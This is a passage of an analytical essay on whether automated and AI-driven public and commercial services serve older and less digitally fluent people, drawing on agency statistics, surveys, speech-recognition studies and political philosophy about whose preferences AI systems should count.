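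In the post-call survey, 87% of respondents said the agency had resolved their issue on the first contact. But only callers who had spoken to an employee could take the survey. Those who had dealt only with automation could leave feedback on the agency's website, but that is little use to people who phoned because they can't use a website.

If the 87% held for every call that an employee handled, employees resolved about 29 million calls. The share of all calls resolved would then be between 31%, if automation resolved none of the calls it handled, and 68%, if it resolved all of them. The audit's figures can't narrow that range.

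In its *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*, the Social Security Administration listed "improving call containment" among its achievements and wrote that self-service and callbacks had "handled" nearly 90% of calls. In a January 2026 statement, it used a stronger word, "resolved", for 90% of calls (Social Security Administration, 2026). According to the auditors' figures, automation and callbacks accounted for 86% of the calls that received service and 63% of all calls, but it is unknown how many they resolved.

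In March 2025 the Social Security Administration's website gave the average waits for the queue and for callbacks, but the agency had removed both by August. Bisignano told lawmakers that the agency had changed its figures to avoid discouraging people from calling, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report*. This reasoning has some merit, since a person who expects to spend an hour on hold might not call. But someone borrowing a neighbour's phone can't easily take a callback, so the useful figure for her was the queue time.

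### The agency's results for 2026

The reported waits have fallen much further since the audit. The average was 5.6 minutes for the year to September 2026, according to *Social Security Administration Reports Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). The Social Security Administration (2026) reported an average of 0.6 minutes for July and no busy signals in the previous four months.

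The July average wait of 0.6 minutes, which counts callbacks as zero, could mean that most callers now get through almost at once. If the agency still offers callbacks only when the queue is longer than five minutes, few callers would then need one, and counting callbacks as zero would hardly change the average. But the average would also be very low if the queue was long and nearly everyone took a callback. Outsiders can't tell which happened because the agency did not say how many callers took callbacks in July or how long they waited for them.

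A table that the Social Security Administration sent to Congress gives fuller figures for October through April, including calls received and callers served. The difference between the two is the number not served.

| National number, October to April | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls received | 48.2 million | 58.8 million | 48.3 million |
| Served by staff | 16.3 million | 17.5 million | 22.9 million |
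| Served by automation | 6.7 million | 24.7 million | 13.2 million |
| Not served | 25.2 million | 16.6 million | 12.2 million |
| Share not served | 52% | 28% | 25% |

This is a large improvement. The agency received almost the same number of calls as two years earlier, but staff answered 40% more of them and the number not served fell by half. The rise in calls answered by staff also benefits people who dislike talking to a machine. The drop in automated calls since 2024–25 may partly reflect the change in how the agency counts them. Yet a quarter of calls still ended without service, while the reported average wait was 8.4 minutes.

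Some of the improvement came from reduced phone service at local offices, which the national figures leave out. Over the same two years, the number of calls local staff answered fell by 20%, from 14.7 million to 11.8 million. Across the national and local lines, staff answered about 12% more calls than before. Callers to local offices waited 13.9 minutes on average, and nearly half of their calls went unserved, though the offices may have passed some to the national number.

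In ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026), critics argue that the Social Security Administration is moving bottlenecks around by temporarily transferring staff. Kathleen Romig, a policy analyst quoted in The Daily Upside's *Has Customer Service Actually Improved at the Social Security Administration?* (2026), found such rapid improvement hard to believe after deep staff cuts, though she hoped she was wrong. Other observers thought service had improved at least slightly. The average wait in a local office fell from about 30 minutes to 21, so moving staff to the phones doesn't seem to have made visitors wait longer. That is reassuring, given how many eligible people lost benefits when the agency closed offices in the past.

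### Would a breakdown by age help?

Neither the audit nor the agency's later figures break down calls by age. Many callers are retired, but others are disabled people of working age or bereaved parents with children. Older people may have made a disproportionate share of the 25 million unserved calls, or they may be more patient and hang up less often. The agency presumably knows the date of birth of most callers who identify themselves, so it could compare age groups among them.

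Breaking the figures down by age could still miss a problem. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked Americans in three age groups to return goods or change orders by chatting to a shop's AI agent. The participants were either White speakers of standard American English or Black speakers of African American English.

| Age | Success rate, standard American English | Success rate, African American English |
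|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% |
| 55+ | 52.1% | 33.4% |

Older speakers of African American English did worst of all, although older speakers of standard English did no worse than younger ones. Pooling participants across dialects would hide this problem, because the youngest and oldest age groups would both have a success rate of roughly 45%. The lowest-scoring group had only 22 people, and Seshadri and colleagues recruited most participants through a website for paid research, so less digitally fluent people of any age were probably rare.

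One study examined a cheaper way to test an AI agent, in which a second AI model plays the customer. The simulated customers were politer than real ones and asked more questions. They made the agent look better than it was on moderately difficult tasks and worse on the hardest ones. Their predictions of its performance were least accurate for speakers of African American English and Indian English. A company that tests its service this way before launch may therefore get the least accurate results for the people its agent serves worst.

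Some organisations lack even a reliable overall figure. Bramwell's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* reports that, according to an official inspection, the US tax service, the IRS, could not show whether its chatbots worked, because its data on them were unreliable and it had set no performance measures. The IRS also replaced its main measure of telephone service in January 2026. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, had criticised how the agency measured phone service.

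### How a badly served group shrinks

A single year's figures can leave people out. Over several years, the people whom a service fails may also stop using it, and then even a perfect survey of users would miss them. In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, Tatsunori Hashimoto and colleagues describe this with a simple rule, applied to each group separately:

next users = current users × retention + newcomers

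Retention is the share of users who stay for another round, and it falls as the service makes more errors for that group. If retention and the number of newcomers stay constant, the group settles at the size where arrivals replace departures:

long-run users = newcomers / (1 − retention)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service has 80 fluent users and 20 less fluent ones. Each round it keeps 95% of the fluent users and gains 4 more, and it keeps 80% of the less fluent users and gains 1 more. The fluent group stays at 80, because it loses 4 users each round and gains 4. The less fluent group shrinks towards 5, the size at which a 20% loss equals the 1 user gained.

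| Round | Fluent users | Less fluent users | Less fluent share | Overall retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 92.0% |
| 1 | 80 | 17 | 17.5% | 92.4% |
| 5 | 80 | 9.9 | 11.0% | 93.3% |
| 10 | 80 | 6.6 | 7.6% | 93.9% |
| Long run | 80 | 5 | 5.9% | 94.1% |

The service has not improved for anyone, but overall retention rises from 92% to 94.1% because fewer of the people likely to leave are still using it. A manager who saw only the last column would think the service was doing well.

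Retraining can make the decline worse, because a shrinking group has less influence on each new version. If the less fluent group's retention fell to 70%, its long-run size would be 3.3 instead of 5.

Hashimoto and colleagues show that this can happen even between groups that start out equal. In one of their examples, a service must choose a single setting for all its users, half of whom want −1 and half of whom want 1. Each user's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the setting and what they want, so the average is lowest at 0, which treats both halves alike. But if a few of the users who want 1 happen to leave, the setting with the lowest average dissatisfaction moves below 0, and more of them leave. With the retention rule in the example, any imbalance eventually grows until the service suits only one half.

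People's reasons for staying differ from service to service. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) suggests that users of a voice-recognition system stay if it identifies them correctly, and that loan applicants stay if the lender approves them. The model suits Social Security's website better than the agency as a whole, because people can abandon the website and phone instead. If they do, the website's satisfaction scores might rise while the phone queue grows.

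### Which customers a service is designed for

Even with complete figures, a company may have little reason to design for customers who will stay whatever it does. *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), by the economist Michael Spence, explains why. A company with no close competitors gains from better quality only if it can raise its price or attract more buyers, and that depends on marginal customers, who are only just willing to buy. The benefit to society depends on what the improvement is worth to all customers. When marginal customers want something different from the rest, the company chooses improvements that suit them rather than those worth most to customers as a whole.

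Suppose a bank has 100 customers who all pay the same yearly fee. Its counter is worth £50 a year to 20 of them and nothing to the other 80, while a better app would be worth £3 a year to each customer. All the customers closest to leaving use the app.

| | Cost to the bank | Extra fees it could charge | Value to all customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the counter | £600 | £0 | £1,000 |
| Improve the app | £250 | £300 | £300 |

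The bank can't raise its fee to pay for the counter, because that would drive away app users who don't want it. So it closes the counter and improves the app, although keeping the counter would have produced a net benefit of £400 and the better app produces only £50. The bank would keep the counter if the people who use it were the ones about to leave. If Spence's argument is right, companies will favour customers who are undecided about staying, and they may not be the most digitally fluent.

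Public services usually have no price to raise, but A/B tests can have a similar effect on them. A test measures the difference between two versions, and only people who would behave differently with each version contribute to that difference. Someone who would finish an online form in either version adds nothing to it, and neither does Cynthia, who has never been online and wouldn't finish the form in either version. The office running the test will learn most about people who are close to being able to finish the form, and will improve it for them.

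Unhappy customers can leave or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Either can alert an organisation that something is wrong, but exit can weaken voice. Hirschman had noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though they were losing business to lorries. The customers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, had switched, and the railways could survive without them because the state covered their losses.

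A phone line could get worse in the same way. As confident and well-connected people move to an app, the callers who remain are less likely to know how to complain, and the complaint form may be online. Less fluent users often can't leave either, when there is only one benefits office or when switching banks means opening an account on a smartphone. Carlos San Juan overcame these obstacles in Spain, but it took nearly 650,000 online signatures.

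Senator Warren complained on behalf of people calling Social Security. In June 2025 her staff called the national number and waited an average of an hour and 45 minutes to reach someone, though many of their calls dropped, Nextgov reported. The agency's published average for that month was 13.3 minutes. The inspector general later put the average for people who stayed on hold at 64.5 minutes.

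## Whether AI makes services easier for less fluent users

An AI phone line that answered at once, understood ordinary speech and did what the caller asked would be far better than an hour on hold. People who phone because they can't use the website would benefit most.

It is reasonable to hope that AI will make services easier for less fluent users, because much of their difficulty has little to do with the task itself. Changing an appointment takes a sentence or two at a reception desk, and software can now handle much of the added difficulty of doing it online.

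### From menus to plain speech

For *AI가 뭔데 이렇게 난리예요?*, the Korean journalist 한 (2026) asked older men around a Seoul park in November about the touchscreens that take orders in restaurants. One man in his seventies complained that there was too much on the screen and that a wrong press sent him back to the beginning while people waited behind him. Another, in his sixties, asks his children for help when he gets stuck and feels bad about asking every time. Most of the men did not know what an AI agent was, although Koreans can already use one called Pickle to book restaurants and hospital appointments, phone customer service lines and shop online.

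If Cynthia had to claim her benefit online, an AI agent could help her a good deal. She could ring a number and explain what she wanted in her own words. The agent could explain any question on the form as many times as she liked, ask her for each answer aloud, notice that a date was missing, and submit the claim. ITU's *Artificial intelligence and ageing* (2026), a report from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, argues that spoken banking and government services could bypass text-heavy menus and let older people manage their money without an intermediary. Cynthia, whose nephew does her banking, might then be able to do it herself.

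Some of the steps at which people drop out would become much easier, but others would hardly change.

| Obstacle | What AI could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the right page | Take the user there from a spoken request | She has to know that the service exists |
| Official wording | Explain it in plain words or another language | She can't easily tell whether the explanation is right |
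| Recovering from an error | Spot it and try again | Mistakes that neither she nor the agent notices |
| Device and connection | Nothing, unless the service works over an ordinary phone | The cost of a smartphone and data |
| Proving identity | Explain what to do | Passwords, documents and face checks |
| Trust | Answer some of her questions | Fear of fraud or of losing personal data |

The man at the kiosk has a way to pay and knows what he wants to eat, so an AI system that took spoken orders would solve nearly all of his problem. It would do much less for someone who fails an identity check. An agent that pays Cynthia's bills needs access to her account, which carries some of the same risks as giving a relative her password.

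Mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose the agent enters Cynthia's savings as £16,000 instead of £1,600, and the benefits office turns her down. She needed the agent because she couldn't manage the form, so she will have trouble checking what it wrote. Somebody then has to decide whether she, the agent's developer or the benefits office is responsible, and she has to find a person who will listen.

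### How well speech recognition copes with older voices

Most spoken services turn speech into text before doing anything else. Researchers usually measure their accuracy by the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

If Cynthia says ten words, and the system gets one wrong and misses another, the rate is 20%.

Two recent tests of speech recognition on older English speakers produced very different results. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave seven systems short clips of people aged 50 or over and found error rates between 0.2% and 2.9%. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 systems about ten hours of older people's spontaneous speech from YouTube and found rates between 13.5% and 36.9%. The choice of systems doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o Transcribe had an error rate of 1.1% in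 the first test and 36.9% in the second, and its Whisper Large v3 had rates of 0.2% and 16.7%.

The recordings probably explain most of the difference. Tay and colleagues discarded poor-quality clips, and some of their speakers may have been as young as 50. Tu and colleagues kept recordings with background noise, distant microphones and some people talking over each other. A call to a benefits office from a kitchen with the radio on is more like the recordings Tu and colleagues used.

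The difference matters a lot for a whole sentence. If each word had a 1% chance of going wrong, independently of the others, a ten-word request would come out perfectly about 90% of the time. At 13.5% it would do so only 23% of the time. (Real errors cluster in noisy stretches, so more sentences would survive than this suggests.)

Many errors are harmless, though. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?* (2026), Whisper Large v3 had an error rate of 8.6% on older people's spontaneous speech. Nearly half of the Whisper models' mistakes were missing words, and the models were especially likely to drop hesitations, which an assistant doesn't need. A language model can also often guess a garbled word from the rest of the sentence.

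Speech recognition has less information to work with when the caller says only "yes", "no" or "Tuesday". Tay and colleagues found error rates of 38.7% to 73.9% on English utterances of fewer than six words, from speakers of all ages. When a recording broke off mid-sentence, the systems sometimes added an ending that nobody had spoken. This is a particular risk for people who speak slowly, because some voice assistants stop recording after a fixed time.

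An ordinary phone line need not make errors much more common. Simulating a landline raised the average error rate for English conversation only from 19.9% to 20.5%, although the rate for people reading aloud rose from 4.1% to 10.4%. So a service that people could reach by landline, without a smartphone, looks technically possible.

It is less clear how many of the errors age itself causes. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review, concludes that systems tend to do worse with older adults than with middle-aged ones. It adds that poor recognition can drive away the people whose recordings would improve it. But Tu and colleagues had no matching group of younger adults for comparison. Their best result for Scottish English, 23.7%, was much worse than their best for older speakers, so a Scottish accent may be a bigger obstacle than age.

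The very old seem to have more trouble with speech recognition. *WildElder* (2025) tested one system on Chinese speakers and found that accuracy was fairly stable from age 70 to 85 but fell markedly after that. The character error rate was 16.9% for men and 10.4% for women. A single average for older people would hide the differences by age and sex.

Speech recognition can also be less accurate for people with dementia. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two Whisper models small enough for a laptop on recordings of 83 older Americans reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. After allowing for age and other characteristics, the word error rate was about 14 percentage points higher for the 25 people with dementia than for the 30 with normal cognition. It was no higher for the 28 people with mild impairment.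 The gap for dementia was smaller with the larger model, so better software may shrink it further.

The 83 participants read from a script, so the study shows whether a computer could recognise their words, not whether they could complete a task by talking to it. All of them took part by video call, and the researchers excluded people with severe impairment, some of whom could not read the commands aloud. They also dropped a command containing a phone number because it produced many errors for everybody, though a bank's assistant would have to handle numbers regularly.

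Text chat avoids the problem of hearing. When Seshadri and colleagues tested a shop's AI agent on real tasks, older speakers of standard English did as well as younger ones, but they did not compare the agent with a website or a human.

### Older people who already use AI

The consulting firm EY surveyed 2,515 people aged 60 to 85 in 16 countries in October and November 2025 for *Understanding older generations' adoption of AI* (2026). About 60% expected AI to be good for them personally, and only 15% had no interest in learning more about it. Those who had tried it mostly liked it, and bad experiences were rare for any use. Learning was the most common use, and 83% of those who used AI for it described their experience as positive.

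This is evidence against the idea that older people simply dislike the technology, but it is weaker evidence that AI makes services easier to use. Learning was the most common use, followed by health and travel, and someone who enjoys asking a chatbot about arthritis may still be unable to book a blood test. When asked about AI handling customer service enquiries, 34% said they trusted it, 47% said they would proceed with caution and 14% said they did not trust it. One respondent, aged 76, was annoyed that companies' AI replies to complaints were long and had "no useful information".

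EY carried out the survey entirely online and acknowledges that only people with internet access and basic computer skills could take part, which affects almost every figure. Only 5% named the lack of a suitable computer or phone as a barrier to using AI, but everyone who answered had some way of getting online. The most popular form of support was a self-paced guide (44%), well ahead of in-person classes (23%), but the survey would have missed most people who needed a class to get online.

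The online method also makes EY's respondents look like keen users. In EY's sample, 57% used generative AI at least once a month, while ITU cites an American survey in which only 8% of people aged 60 or over used AI. The online method must account for some of this gap, but not all of it, because the two surveys also differ in their countries and questions.

The regional differences may have a similar cause. In the Middle East, Africa and India, 41% of respondents were quite or very familiar with AI, compared with 12% in North America. EY suggests that good online government services in places like the United Arab Emirates may have helped. Another possibility is that where few older people go online, those who answer an online survey are unusually well educated or well off.

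EY worked on the report with Microsoft and OpenAI, which both sell AI, and with a non-profit that teaches older people to use technology. The partners therefore have a reason to emphasise optimism, though the report includes many unflattering numbers. The most common barrier was worry that AI would take people's personal data (41%), followed by not knowing which tool to use (34%). Smaller studies often recruit online too. *AI and Independence* (2026), from AARP's AgeTech Collaborative, draws on 19 people aged 50 or over who kept a three-day online diary about AI.

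### A pilot in 110 Indian villages

HelpAge International, a network of organisations for older people, ran an in-person programme with EY and two Indian partners in Bihar, Tamil Nadu, Puducherry and West Bengal. It taught older villagers what AI is and how to use it safely. According to *An inclusive digital future for older people* (HelpAge International, 2026), 4,137 people completed the programme, with support from eight "Digital Champions" and 40 village volunteers.

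That is an impressive number, and it probably includes many people who would never have answered EY's survey. It shows that a programme can reach older people in villages and that thousands of them will finish it. But a count of people who finished doesn't measure how many could claim a pension with an AI assistant three months later, or how many could have done so without the course.

The programme had one champion or volunteer for every 86 people who finished, or about one for every two villages. That is fewer staff than a permanent office in each village would need, but the programme still depended on people. ITU reviewed 14 programmes worldwide and also lists community networks and local outreach among the common ingredients of success. AI may reduce how much human help older people need, but someone may still have to introduce them to it.

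### Vulnerable bank customers in the UK

Many bank customers already have to deal with AI whether or not they have taken a course. The Payments Association's *How AI-powered banking tools are failing vulnerable customers* (2026) reports a survey of 2,000 UK adults that the industry body commissioned from the polling company Opinium in April 2026.

| | Vulnerable | Not vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Use automated telephone systems | 51% | 41% |
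| Use accessibility settings | 36% | 24% |
| Chatbot users who say chatbots make banking harder | 28% | 19% |
| Could not complete a task because a digital or AI tool did not work for them | 17% | 5% |
| Want easier access to a real person | 39% | 28% |

The figures show that vulnerable customers use more of these tools. The association calls them faster adopters, but the figures don't show that they started using the tools sooner. They were also more than three times as likely to report a failed task, and access to a human was the improvement they asked for most. Some described repeated exchanges with a chatbot that wouldn't put them through to anyone. One said that AI had blocked an application because of a registered power of attorney, which is how many people formally act for an older relative.

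The survey followed the FCA in counting as vulnerable anyone with a health condition, little financial resilience, a recent upheaval such as a bereavement or job loss, or limited capability. That takes in 59% of adults, many of whom are fluent online. Limited capability, which includes poor digital skills, applied to only 3%, or about 60 people. Of those, 24.3% had failed to complete a task, but the group is so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%. The 17% is therefore mainly a finding about people with health or money problems, and less fluent users may well fail more often.

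The online method also excludes the people with the greatest difficulty. *Digital inclusion in the age of AI* (Horton, 2026) puts the number of UK adults who don't use the internet at 1.8 million. In Ipsos' telephone survey, 15% of adults lacked at least one of the most basic digital skills. The two measures differ, but a group of 3% that also includes people with low financial literacy looks much too small.

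The failure rates can be misleading, as the figures by age show. They fall steadily from 18% among people aged 18 to 34 to 6% among those aged 65 or over. The association says this is because younger people use the tools most and so run into their limits most often. The percentages are shares of people, not attempts, and they include people who never tried the tools. A rate of 6% could mean that every older customer used AI tools and 6 in 100 had trouble, or that only 10 in 100 used them and 6 of those 10 had trouble. Low use probably explains at least part of the pattern, since among vulnerable customers, 65% of those under 35 use budgeting apps, compared with 10% of those 65 or over.

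Heavier use could also explain some of the gap between 17% and 5%. If vulnerable customers are younger on average, or use more tools, they have more chances for something to go wrong. The published percentages don't adjust for this. They also combine AI with other digital tools, so a frozen banking app could count as a failure. And they don't show how the same people would have fared with the old website or a phone queue.

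Many of the failures were not final, but 27% of the vulnerable customers who had one gave up on the task. That is between 4 and 5 in every 100 vulnerable adults. Another 14% relied on somebody else to finish it, and 14% lost money or had another money problem, such as a missed payment.

The association represents payment firms that want customers to adopt their tools, so its findings call for some caution, though it has less to gain from reporting that customers want staff, who are expensive. Vulnerable people aren't the only ones who want a human, as 28% of the others did too. Wanting a human doesn't mean they want to get rid of the chatbot. A customer may be happy to get her balance from AI and still want to speak to a person when her husband dies.

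### What a trial would have to show

A trial could settle much of this if it recruited people by post, by phone or at the surgery, because an online advert would miss many less fluent users. It would randomly assign people to an AI assistant or the existing service for something they actually needed to do, such as booking an appointment or claiming a benefit. The researchers would then check whether each person saw the doctor or received the right amount of money. They would have to count abandoned attempts as failures and record how much help each person had.

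Such a trial need not be enormous. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates in the two groups. The values 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise in success from 50% to 60%, each group would need about 384 people.

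A trial that assigned whole villages would need more people, because neighbours tend to resemble each other. With 38 people per village and a modest correlation between neighbours (0.05), it would need about 1,100 people per group. A programme as large as HelpAge International's would have enough people, and half the villages could start a few months later to serve as the comparison group.

The trial design would also have to specify what happens to the offline route. In an invented example, 40 of 100 less fluent users can complete a task online and two-thirds of the other 60 can do it by phone, so 80 succeed in total. An AI assistant then raises the number who succeed online to 60. If the phone line stays open and still works for two-thirds of the rest, about 87 succeed. If the organisation closes the phone line because the assistant is doing so well, only 60 do. A trial that compared the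 assistant only with the old website would show the same 20-point improvement in both cases.

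## Whose preferences ought to count

If an AI assistant did so well in a trial that a health service wanted to close its phone line, the trial could measure how many people would lose access and how much easier booking would become for everyone else. But those results wouldn't settle whether the trade-off was fair, or whether the people who would lose access should have had a say in it.

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers can't avoid moral questions like this by building AI that learns what society wants and acts on it, as some AI researchers have hoped to do, because society has no single view to learn. Designers first have to decide whose views to include (standing), how to identify them (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). These decisions affect the results, and designers can't leave them to the AI, because it can't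 learn anyone's views until someone specifies whose to include. Baum compares this to the history of voting, in which women first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

A developer whose assistant learns only from its own users has therefore already answered the question of standing, perhaps without noticing.

### Users, or everyone affected?

One of Baum's examples is a self-driving car. Driving fast saves the occupants time but causes more pollution. If the car learns from its occupants how fast to drive, people outside it have no influence on its speed.

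There is a case for counting the preferences of a service's users, because they know the service well, often pay for it, and show through their choices what they do with it. A bakery that designs its ordering app for the app's users wrongs nobody, since anyone who dislikes the app can walk in or buy bread elsewhere.

The main alternative is the all-affected principle, the idea that if a collective decision affects you, you should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017) explains in *The All Affected Interests Principle* that this is attractive because people who have no say in such decisions are likely to be subject to forces they can barely control.

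A woman who has never been online must claim a benefit from the only office that pays it. The office is redesigning its online form and may close its counter. If only the form's users count, her preferences don't, although closing the counter would affect her more than any of them. The office could also reduce the number of people it has to consider by making the form harder to use. She had some control at the bakery because she could leave. She can't leave this office, so she needs either a say in its decisions or a requirement that it consider her interests. The same is true for a customer of the last bank that will serve her without a smartphone.

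The all-affected principle gives the woman at the counter standing, but it is hard to say who else should have it. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones, and whether a decision must actually affect someone or a possible effect is enough. The second question matters in her case. Closing the counter would affect her, but a decision to keep it arguably would not, because she would lose nothing. If only actual effects count, her right to a say in the decision would depend on its outcome.

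The political philosopher Robert Goodin identified this circle in his 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*. He escapes it by including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in principle could give nearly everybody a vote on nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees that this is the only coherent reading of the all-affected principle, but objects that it defeats the principle's original purpose, which was to determine who should take part.

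The objection is serious for a theory of democracy, but less so for a benefits office with four or five options. The office can list the options and include everyone whose access, money or time would differ noticeably between them. That covers the woman, anyone who would have to help her, and the claimants who would wait longer if the counter used up staff time. The office could still miss people if its list is too short, since it won't look for people who need a home visit if it has never thought of offering one.

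*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* also points out that if a right to take part rests on people's interests, it isn't obvious that everyone's right should be equal. A fluent claimant may gain two minutes from the new form, while the woman may lose her income. Giving each of them one vote ignores that difference, but weighting the votes would require someone to measure the stakes.

People can have standing without having a vote, however. Children can't vote, but Baum suggests that excluding them may do little damage if their parents have a say. Adults who are less digitally fluent can speak for themselves if someone asks them in a way they can answer. Whether anyone else may speak for them is a separate and more delicate question.

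### What people choose and what is good for them

Once the office has decided to include the woman, it has to find out what she wants. Her preferences are what she would choose from the options she has, while her interests are what would make her life go better, such as having enough money and being able to see a doctor. The two often match, so asking people what they want is a good way to start.

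What people seem to prefer depends on how their preferences are measured. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would speed, while one that learned from her answers to a questionnaire would save energy. Banks face a similar choice. Age UK found that many more older people want a branch for some tasks than mainly use one, so a bank that counts visits will probably close more branches than one that asks customers what they want. Visits depend partly on how far away the branch is, and people can easily tell an interviewer they want one nearby even if they would rarely use it. A bank that picks whichever measure supports its existing plan imposes its own view while appearing to consult its customers.

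Preferences can also adjust to what people can get. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called a preference adaptive when being unable to have something makes a person stop wanting it, without her deciding to. He distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to be content with what one can't change.

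Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes severely malnourished women in a dry part of southern India who did not think of themselves as malnourished. They apparently felt no anger about their situation until a government programme showed them that life could be different. A satisfaction survey before the programme might have found little wrong. Nussbaum concluded that governments should judge how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, not only by how satisfied they are.

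Some people who say they have no reason to go online may have struggled with a borrowed tablet and then decided that it had nothing they wanted. Taking them at their word could deprive them of something they would enjoy.

People who have resigned themselves to the internet can have adaptive preferences too. A customer whose branch closed four years ago may say the app is fine because she has stopped thinking about the branch. Cynthia says she is glad to have family to help. She may well be, but someone who had given up hope of banking on her own might say the same. A bank that treats growing use of its app as proof that customers prefer it can use the effects of past branch closures to justify more closures. Baum's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* considers how people might deliberately exploit this kind of weakness by changing the values that an AI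 system is built to follow.

Refusing to go online can also be a considered choice. Andrew avoids parking apps although he banks online without trouble, so he isn't consoling himself for something he can't do. Some people stay offline because they fear fraud, which is a sensible worry for anyone who couldn't easily replace their savings. A woman of 90 may prefer to spend her time on things other than learning passwords. Dismissing these reasons as adaptive would be insulting, and an organisation that wants to close its counter has an interest in doing so.

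Elster's idea suggests a rough test, because an adaptive preference should change when the missing option becomes available. A library could lend the woman a tablet and send somebody to teach her at home. A bank could reopen a counter for three months and see whether customers who seemed content with the app come back. If the woman learns to use the tablet and still prefers the counter, her preference is hard to explain as sour grapes. The test can mislead, though. She may need more lessons than the library can offer, or she may like the tablet mainly because she enjoys the teacher's visits.

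Nussbaum's approach reduces the need to guess whether the woman's preference is really her own. Nussbaum cared more about whether people can do something than whether they do it, since a person with plenty of food may choose to fast. By that standard, the office should make sure the woman can claim her benefit but should not insist that she claim it online. If the office doubts that her preference is her own, it has good reason to offer her another option, but that doubt is a weak reason to remove an option she already has.

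### People who give an AI poor instructions

In every conversation, an AI assistant has to work out what somebody wants. In October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions, though it still treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value.

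Following users' instructions is a reasonable starting point, because an instruction is usually better evidence of what someone wants than a guess based on their age, and following it respects the person. But giving clear instructions is a skill, and less fluent users have had less practice. A patient may write "the doctor thing wont work" without saying which app she is using or what she wants to do. She can't ask for a phone line if she doesn't know one exists, and she may not bother to ask if other organisations have always sent her back to their websites. When Cynthia's nephew types for her, his instructions show what he thinks she wants, which may differ from what she actually wants.

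OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. It warns that a model that follows instructions only literally will fail people in situations they didn't foresee. It also warns against the opposite mistake, a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". OpenAI wants the model to point out what a person may have overlooked and then let her decide.

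The revised Model Spec illustrates this with a user who once asked the model not to let him order sweets on impulse, and who now wants a lava cake. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), the model should ask whether he wants to make an exception or wait a little before deciding, rather than just placing the order or refusing.

In the same way, an assistant that took the patient's message literally would start troubleshooting the app. One that guessed from her spelling that she was old might give her only a phone number, which would annoy her if she was 30 and in a hurry. The assistant could instead ask whether she would like to phone or try the app again, or tell her how to do both. Explaining both would add a few seconds of reading for a fluent patient, but it would also work for people who wouldn't know how to answer the question.

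The revision includes other guidance that could help less fluent users. As 日本時事新聞 reports, the model should carry over preferences and corrections from earlier conversations so that people don't have to repeat them, and it should distinguish what a user told it from what it inferred. If Cynthia has mentioned once that she has no smartphone, the model should remember that, and it shouldn't conclude that she can use an app because her nephew used one through her account. OpenAI also doesn't want the model to turn a request for help into an unwanted lecture, so a person who wants a form filled in shouldn't have to sit through a lesson on how to do it.

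It is uncertain how much this will help in practice. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the document, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that users can direct a model only within limits set by the business that deploys it. A bank could presumably still limit its assistant to questions about the app. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The lava cake example is fairly easy because the user had already stated his wish clearly. A less fluent user may never have done so, and someone who never opens a chatbot gives it no instructions.

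### Two minutes for many or access for a few

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the health service replaces its phone line with an online assistant. A million patients each save two minutes a year. A hundred patients can't use the assistant and go without a doctor for a year. To make the two effects comparable, suppose going without a doctor is as bad for each of them as losing 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) of free time.

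If patients voted for whatever suited them, they would reject the phone line by a million to a hundred. Baum warns that "one person, one vote" can produce a tyranny of the majority, and training an AI on the votes could amplify even a narrow majority. Counting every interaction would be no better. Baum gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from whoever talked to it most and was soon repeating obscenities that many people didn't want to hear.

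Asking how strongly people feel would help, but it requires comparing the strength of different people's feelings. Baum adds that some people hold values they won't trade for anything, such as never putting their savings online, and two such values can conflict.

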